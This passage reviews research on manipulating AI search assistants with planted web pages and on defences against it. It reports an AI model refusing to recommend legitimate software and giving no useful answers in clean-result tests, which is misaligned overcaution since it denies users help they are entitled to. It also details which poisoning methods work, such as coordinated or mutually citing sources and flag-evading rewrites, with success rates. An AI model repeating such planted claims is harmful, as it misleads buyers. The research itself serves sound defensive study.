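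Reasoning before answering seemed to make models more likely to recommend the fake. A small Qwen model recommended it in 57% of cases with reasoning and 39% without, and a small GLM model in 80% and 72%. The size of the effect is uncertain because the same models also reasoned in the main test, where they recommended the fake in only 46% and 73% of cases. Using those figures would make the gaps much smaller.

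Longer reasoning accompanied better answers in one situation. Models wrote about six times as much reasoning when they mentioned the fake but rejected it as when they recommended it. The extra reasoning may have led the models to detect the fake, or they may have written more because they had already noticed a problem.

### Four defences and their costs

Luo and Chen tried four defences. They tested the own-knowledge filter and the re-ranking on the six open models, and the other two on all twelve.

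| Defence | Effect on fakes | Legitimate recommendations lost |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptical prompt | Fooled rate rose from 43% to 53% | Not measured |
| Keep only brands the model names without searching | Removed 95% | 68% |
| Keep only brands found on at least four of the ten pages | Removed 90% | 63% |
| Put edited sites first and user posts last | Removed 17% | None discarded |

The sceptical prompt told models to give less weight to unfamiliar brands that lacked support from several independent sources. It barely changed the open models' average but backfired on most commercial models. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate rose from 40% to 84%, Claude Opus 4.7's from 48% to 80%, and Gemini 3 Flash's from 13% to 44%.

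Luo and Chen suggest that the prompt draws a model's attention to a name it would otherwise have ignored. The prompt's mention of several sources may also be a cause. The fake appeared on three pages, while about half of the real brands the models recommended appeared on fewer. A model that followed the prompt by counting pages would therefore have favoured the fake over many real brands. The prompt that helped somewhat with YouTube adverts asked about the speaker's intentions and incentives, which doesn't invite counting.

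The two filters removed most fakes but also about two-thirds of the useful advice. The own-knowledge filter would block any battery released after the model's training ended. The page-count filter worked only because Luo and Chen set its threshold one above the number of altered pages. With a threshold of three, it caught 2% of the fakes and still discarded 49% of the real recommendations. A seller could also defeat the stricter threshold by getting the brand onto a fourth page.

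Re-ranking pages by type of site kept every page and helped all six models slightly. It corrected 219 answers but made 106 others wrong, presumably because some of the altered pages were on edited sites and moved up the list. The "edited" group also included brands' official sites, so this defence would have moved the battery maker's own page towards the top.

### Assistants that search for themselves

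FORGE gave every model a fixed set of pages, whereas *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested models that choose what to search for. Its benchmark, SearchGEO, has 44 questions, 11 each on health, finance, law and consumer technology. For each question, the researchers invented a product or service, such as a supplement for type 2 diabetes, and wrote pages promoting it.

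A model's first search always returned saved Google results with the planted material mixed in. Later searches on the same topic could return the planted material again, while searches on other topics went to the live web. Each of 13 models answered every question once with clean results and six times with different kinds of planted material. Another model then judged whether each answer recommended the invented product.

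With clean results, no model did. With planted material, Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did, GPT-5.4-mini did in 0.8% of cases, and Gemini 3 Flash did in 31.4%. The average was 13.4%, but the rate varied greatly with the kind of manipulation.

| Planted material | Average success |
|---|---|
| Text that human visitors cannot see (two versions) | 0.3% and 2.4% |
| A search summary that does not match its page | 1.2% |
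| One source that looks authoritative | 14.2% |
| Three sources that seem to agree independently | 24.8% |
| Three sources that cite one another | 37.2% |

Tricks aimed at the software rarely worked. The pages that succeeded looked like ordinary evidence, and marketing tries to look like ordinary evidence too.

Adding distinct sources made Gemini 3 Flash, the only model Chen and colleagues tested in this part, much more likely to recommend the invented product. It did so in 39% of cases with one source, 55% with two and 77% with three that seemed independent. Repeating one source made almost no difference. This fits the earlier finding that Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted reworded reports more readily than identical ones. Reworded versions of a battery maker's press release could therefore have the same effect as distinct sources.

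Position in the results had no significant effect, which seems to contradict FORGE. However, Chen and colleagues moved three planted pages together, while FORGE moved only one. Three pages that agree may be persuasive anywhere on the list.

Planted pages could also change an answer without getting their product recommended. A judge scored from 0 to 1 how far each answer had moved from the reference answer towards the seller's claim. Chen and colleagues subtracted the score for the same model and question with clean results. When sources that cited one another did not get the product recommended, they still moved 15% of the answers by at least 0.3. Even Claude Sonnet's answers moved that far in 8 of 264 cases. Similarly, an assistant might recommend a rival's battery but adopt the idea from the maker's page that a 40% saving is normal.

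A defensive prompt worked better here than in FORGE. It instructed models to grade sources by quality, look for two or three independent ones, and treat web pages as possibly hostile. It cut the success rate from 31% to 25% for Gemini 3 Flash, from 20% to 13% for DeepSeek V4 Flash, and from 17% to 6% for MiniMax M2.7. But it did not help Gemini against sources that cited one another (66% without the prompt and 68% with it), perhaps because those pages seemed to be the independent sources Gemini had been instructed to find.

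The software around a model also affects the results. Chen and colleagues ran the same three models inside OpenClaw, an open-source assistant program with its own standing instructions. Success rates fell for DeepSeek and MiniMax, but for Gemini the success rate of a single authoritative-looking source rose from 27% to 59%. Developers therefore need to test the model, the prompt and the surrounding program together.

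### Rejecting legitimate products

A model can score 0% on SearchGEO by refusing to recommend anything unfamiliar. The 44 questions don't measure how often a model rejects legitimate products, so it's unclear from them whether Claude Sonnet did this. To check for this problem, Chen and colleagues ran a separate test that asked which add-on to install in OpenClaw for ten sensitive jobs, such as running a payroll.

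| Result in ten cases | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Clean results: rejected OpenClaw or its add-ons as fake or unsafe | 8 | 0 |
| Clean results: gave no useful answer | 10 | 0 |
| Planted results: recommended an invented add-on | 0 | 10 |

Claude recommended none of the fakes, but it also gave no useful answers. GPT-5.4-mini was helpful when the results were clean, but it recommended every fake and supplied the command to install it. In the main test, the same model had resisted over 99% of the planted material. It searched little in that test, and Chen and colleagues think it relied on what it already knew about health, money and software. That knowledge didn't help it with new add-ons, and it probably wouldn't help with a new battery.

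Claude's caution seemed to depend on the stakes. When the researchers changed four of the jobs so that the add-on could only read information, Claude stopped calling OpenClaw fake or unsafe, though it still gave no useful answer in three of the four. It also rejected none of 11 other legitimate tools. These samples are very small, but they show why a test needs legitimate products as well as fakes. The vigilance score from the Sokoban experiment would suit such a test because it gives no credit for rejecting everything.

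### Why the two rankings disagree

Four models were tested on both benchmarks. The table also includes two smaller versions of FORGE. In one, Luo and Chen replaced the top three pages with entirely invented reviews. In the other, they swapped brands on English pages about smartphones, skincare and restaurants.

| Model | FORGE, main test | FORGE, invented reviews | FORGE, English pages | SearchGEO |
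|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 13.3% | 56% | 60% | 31.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.4% | 99% | 87% | 21.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.8% | 24% | 47% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.6% | 85% | 50% | 9.1% |

Gemini 3 Flash did best of all the models in FORGE's main test and worst in SearchGEO. Claude Sonnet did badly in FORGE's main test but had a perfect result in SearchGEO. Claude also beat Gemini 3 Flash in both of the smaller FORGE tests, so much of the difference between the two benchmarks' results probably comes from the pages rather than the scoring.

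FORGE's main test used genuine pages with one name changed, so a model could detect the fake only by noticing that the name was unfamiliar. In SearchGEO, a language model drafted the planted pages, and Claude sometimes remarked that they looked coordinated. When Luo and Chen switched from swapped names to invented reviews for the same 75 products, Claude was fooled less often (24% of the time, down from 47%), while Gemini 3 Flash was fooled more often (56%, up from 19%). Claude seems to be better at spotting invented articles than small changes to real ones. Its SearchGEO score is therefore weak evidence of how it would treat a battery maker's website, which is a real page about a real product.

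Language had a similar effect. SearchGEO is in English, and FORGE's main test is in Chinese. Moving from Chinese to English pages in matching categories raised Gemini 3 Flash's rate from 22% to 60% and lowered Claude's from 67% to 47%. The English test had only 30 products, which were different from those in the Chinese test.

The pages cannot explain the whole difference, because Claude's rate never fell to zero in FORGE. The task probably explains some of the rest. FORGE asks for five suggestions, so a fake has to take only one of five places, and recommending a bad restaurant does little harm. SearchGEO asks about health, money and legal trouble, where standard advice exists and a cautious model has more reason to stick to it. The models in SearchGEO could also search again, but this probably made little difference, because only 36 of Claude's 711 searches reached the live web.

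Scoring affected how high the models scored more than how they ranked. Both tests count a hedged recommendation as a success for the seller. SearchGEO averages over six kinds of planted material, and three of them almost never work, which lowers every model's score. The kind most like FORGE's three altered pages uses three sources that seem to agree independently. On that kind, Gemini 3 Flash scored 73% and Claude still scored 0%. Nobody has changed the language, pages and task one at a time, so their separate effects remain unknown.

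### A prompt that flags questionable listings

Bagga, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *E-GEO*, studied sellers who rewrite their product descriptions. The researchers paired each of 13,746 shopping requests, adapted from a Reddit forum about durable goods, with ten Amazon listings. Five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, ranked the ten listings after one had changed. The models had instructions to rank manipulative descriptions lower and to name any that looked questionable.

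Rewriting a listing in the style of an advert lowered it by 1.2 to 2.3 places on average, depending on the model. An authoritative tone, which had slightly helped web pages with GPT-3.5, now lowered listings by up to 1.4 places. The researchers also tried 14 openly manipulative styles on 200 requests, and the styles that models flagged more often generally ranked lower. GPT-5 flagged all the listings stuffed with superlatives and moved them down by 4.1 places on average.

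Bagga and colleagues then had another model repeatedly revise the rewriting instructions so that the listings would rank well without being flagged. Instructions that had asked for superlatives gradually came to ask for neutral, factual prose. All five models now flagged fewer than 8% of the listings, and GPT-5 moved them up by half a place. Bagga and colleagues conclude that, with this clause in the prompt, sellers gain by improving their content rather than by manipulating the model.

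That conclusion is too generous for a claim like "cuts bills by 40%". The models could see only the listings, so they could not check a figure that was calmly stated but untested. Every main experiment also included the clause, so the results don't show how the models would have ranked the listings without it. The clause may seem more effective than FORGE's sceptical prompt because a model can see superlatives in the text but can't tell from the writing that a brand name has been swapped.

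### Demoting pages written for AI systems

A defence from September 2026 targets the neutral, well-cited style that AutoGEO produces. Li, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation*, call it GEO Defender. Its first stage trains a small model that ranks pages before the assistant reads them. For each page d, the researchers compare the probability that the new ranker and the old one give it among the candidates:

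r(d) = log[new probability / old probability]

Training then minimises

loss = −log σ(β × [r(preferred page) − r(optimised page)])

where σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the preference counts. The preferred page is either the original version of the optimised page or another relevant page. Suppose the new ranker raises an independent battery test from 0.20 to 0.30 and lowers the maker's optimised page from 0.40 to 0.15. The difference in r is then log 4, or about 1.39. With β = 1, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.22. A further term discourages the ranker from favouring one ordinary page over another.

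The second stage adds written rules to the assistant's prompt. Another model derives them by comparing cases where the assistant handled optimised pages well with cases where it handled them badly. Some rules describe warning signs, and others describe good pages that share those signs, so that the assistant doesn't reject those pages.

Li and colleagues built the defence from 36 examples and tested it on 616, each with one optimised page among ten. Four of the seven optimisation methods in the test were not used to build it. The table shows average results across five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. These two are among the newest models in any of these controlled tests, though newer models have since replaced them.

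| Defence | Answers that used the optimised page | Use of ordinary pages, compared with clean results |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 87.8% |
| Removing pages with statistically unusual text | 50.0% | 87.7% |
| Fixed safety prompt | 47.0% | 83.3% |
| GEO Defender | 6.2% | 94.1% |

The fixed prompt barely helped on average. It helped more with GPT-5.5, where it reduced use of the optimised page from 45% to 36%, but it also reduced use of ordinary pages from 90% to 72%. With the same model, GEO Defender reduced use of the optimised page to 5% and kept use of ordinary pages at 87%. The ranker alone achieved most of the gain without the written advice: GPT-5.5 used the optimised page 10% of the time and ordinary pages 99% of the time.

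However, the first column shows how often an answer relied on the optimised page, not how often it repeated something false. The optimised pages kept the facts of the originals. If the battery maker ran its page through AutoGEO, GEO Defender would rank the new version below the old one, even though both contain the untested 40% claim. It could also demote an independent laboratory's report if the laboratory had hired a GEO agency to make it easier to find. GEO Defender protects competition among pages, but a developer would still need a separate way to discount the claims on them.

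### Tests on live services

Controlled tests assume that the planted page reaches the model. Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption on ten live AI search services in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*. Southern reported on this experiment, which used the invented concept. His article mentioned four tools, but according to the paper, eight of the ten services cited the researchers' posts within seven days.

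The site mattered more than the number of posts. In matched comparisons, one article on a site that the services often cited had more effect than over 20 posts on a site they seldom cited. Each service drew between 21% and 71% of its citations from just 20 websites. The researchers also checked 22 publishing platforms, most of them linked to frequently cited sites, and found that 15 had low or moderate barriers to opening an account and posting.

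Liu and colleagues also paid a GEO provider $14 to promote an invented research topic. The provider published 13 posts, and one service cited its material within an hour. This single purchase confirms that paid GEO can work, but it doesn't support the providers' advertised success rates. The citation also doesn't mean the answer endorsed the topic.

For *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) published one page on each of 56 topics with little reliable coverage, then questioned ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about those topics. The planted page appeared in 31% of answers, and in 42% when it was on a site that search engines could find more easily. Only 26.8% of the answers that cited or used the page included a warning. Sceptical questions reduced the page's success only slightly, so a homeowner cannot rely on asking "Is this really true?"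 about a little-known battery. All the questions contained the terms that the planted pages targeted, and the assistants would probably have found those pages less often with broader questions.

Assistants also sound confident in everyday shopping advice, even without planted pages. In *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026) took 117 real product questions from public chat records and asked each one three times in September 2026. They collected 1,536 responses from ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews, some of them through the programming interfaces (APIs) that OpenAI and Google offer developers.

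| Measure, consumer versions | ChatGPT | Gemini | AI Overviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| States a personal preference, such as "my pick" | 79% | 7% | 2% |
| Calls a product the best | 73% | 43% | 48% |
| Overlap in products when asked again | 18% | 29% | 42% |

The first two rows cover answers that recommended a product. The overlap is the number of products two answers share, divided by the total number of different products they name. ChatGPT stated a preference most often and changed its list the most. Someone who reads "my pick" would not guess that asking again could produce a mostly different list. The figures somewhat overstate how much the lists changed, because the researchers counted "iPhone 14" and "Apple iPhone 14" as different products. They also cover the whole list, not just the favourite.

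The sources differed too. Manufacturers and brands made up 16% of the websites shown in AI Overviews, and retailers and marketplaces another 18%, although the researchers did not check these labels systematically. The audit did not test whether the recommended products were any good.

The audit also found that, when asked the same question at nearly the same moment, the consumer version of ChatGPT and its API shared only 12% of the websites they cited. Manufacturers' sites appeared more often through the API. FORGE and SearchGEO both tested models outside consumer products, so their results may not match what a homeowner would see in the app.

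### Answers that get the wrong score

None of these tests measures how much confidence an assistant places in a projection. An assistant could recommend an independently tested battery but repeat a forecast as fact, adding that "the home-battery market will reach $90 billion by 2030". FORGE and SearchGEO would both count this as a good answer because the planted product is absent.

The tests could also fail a good answer. Suppose the assistant writes, "This battery is worth considering, but nobody independent has tested the 40% saving." If that battery were the planted product, both tests would count the answer as a failure, just as if it had repeated every claim on the page. This rule makes sense for products that don't exist, since they shouldn't be recommended even with a caveat. But for a real battery with an exaggerated figure, the cautious recommendation may be the best answer.

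Researchers could adapt FORGE's method to measure the missing part. They could save ten pages about home batteries, change "could reach $90 billion" to "will reach $90 billion" on the maker's page, and ask the model before and after the change how likely that outcome is. If the answer rose from 3% to 20%, the wording alone would have added 17 percentage points. A second test could reuse the matched pair of pages from the maker and the laboratory to check that the model still trusts an independent source.
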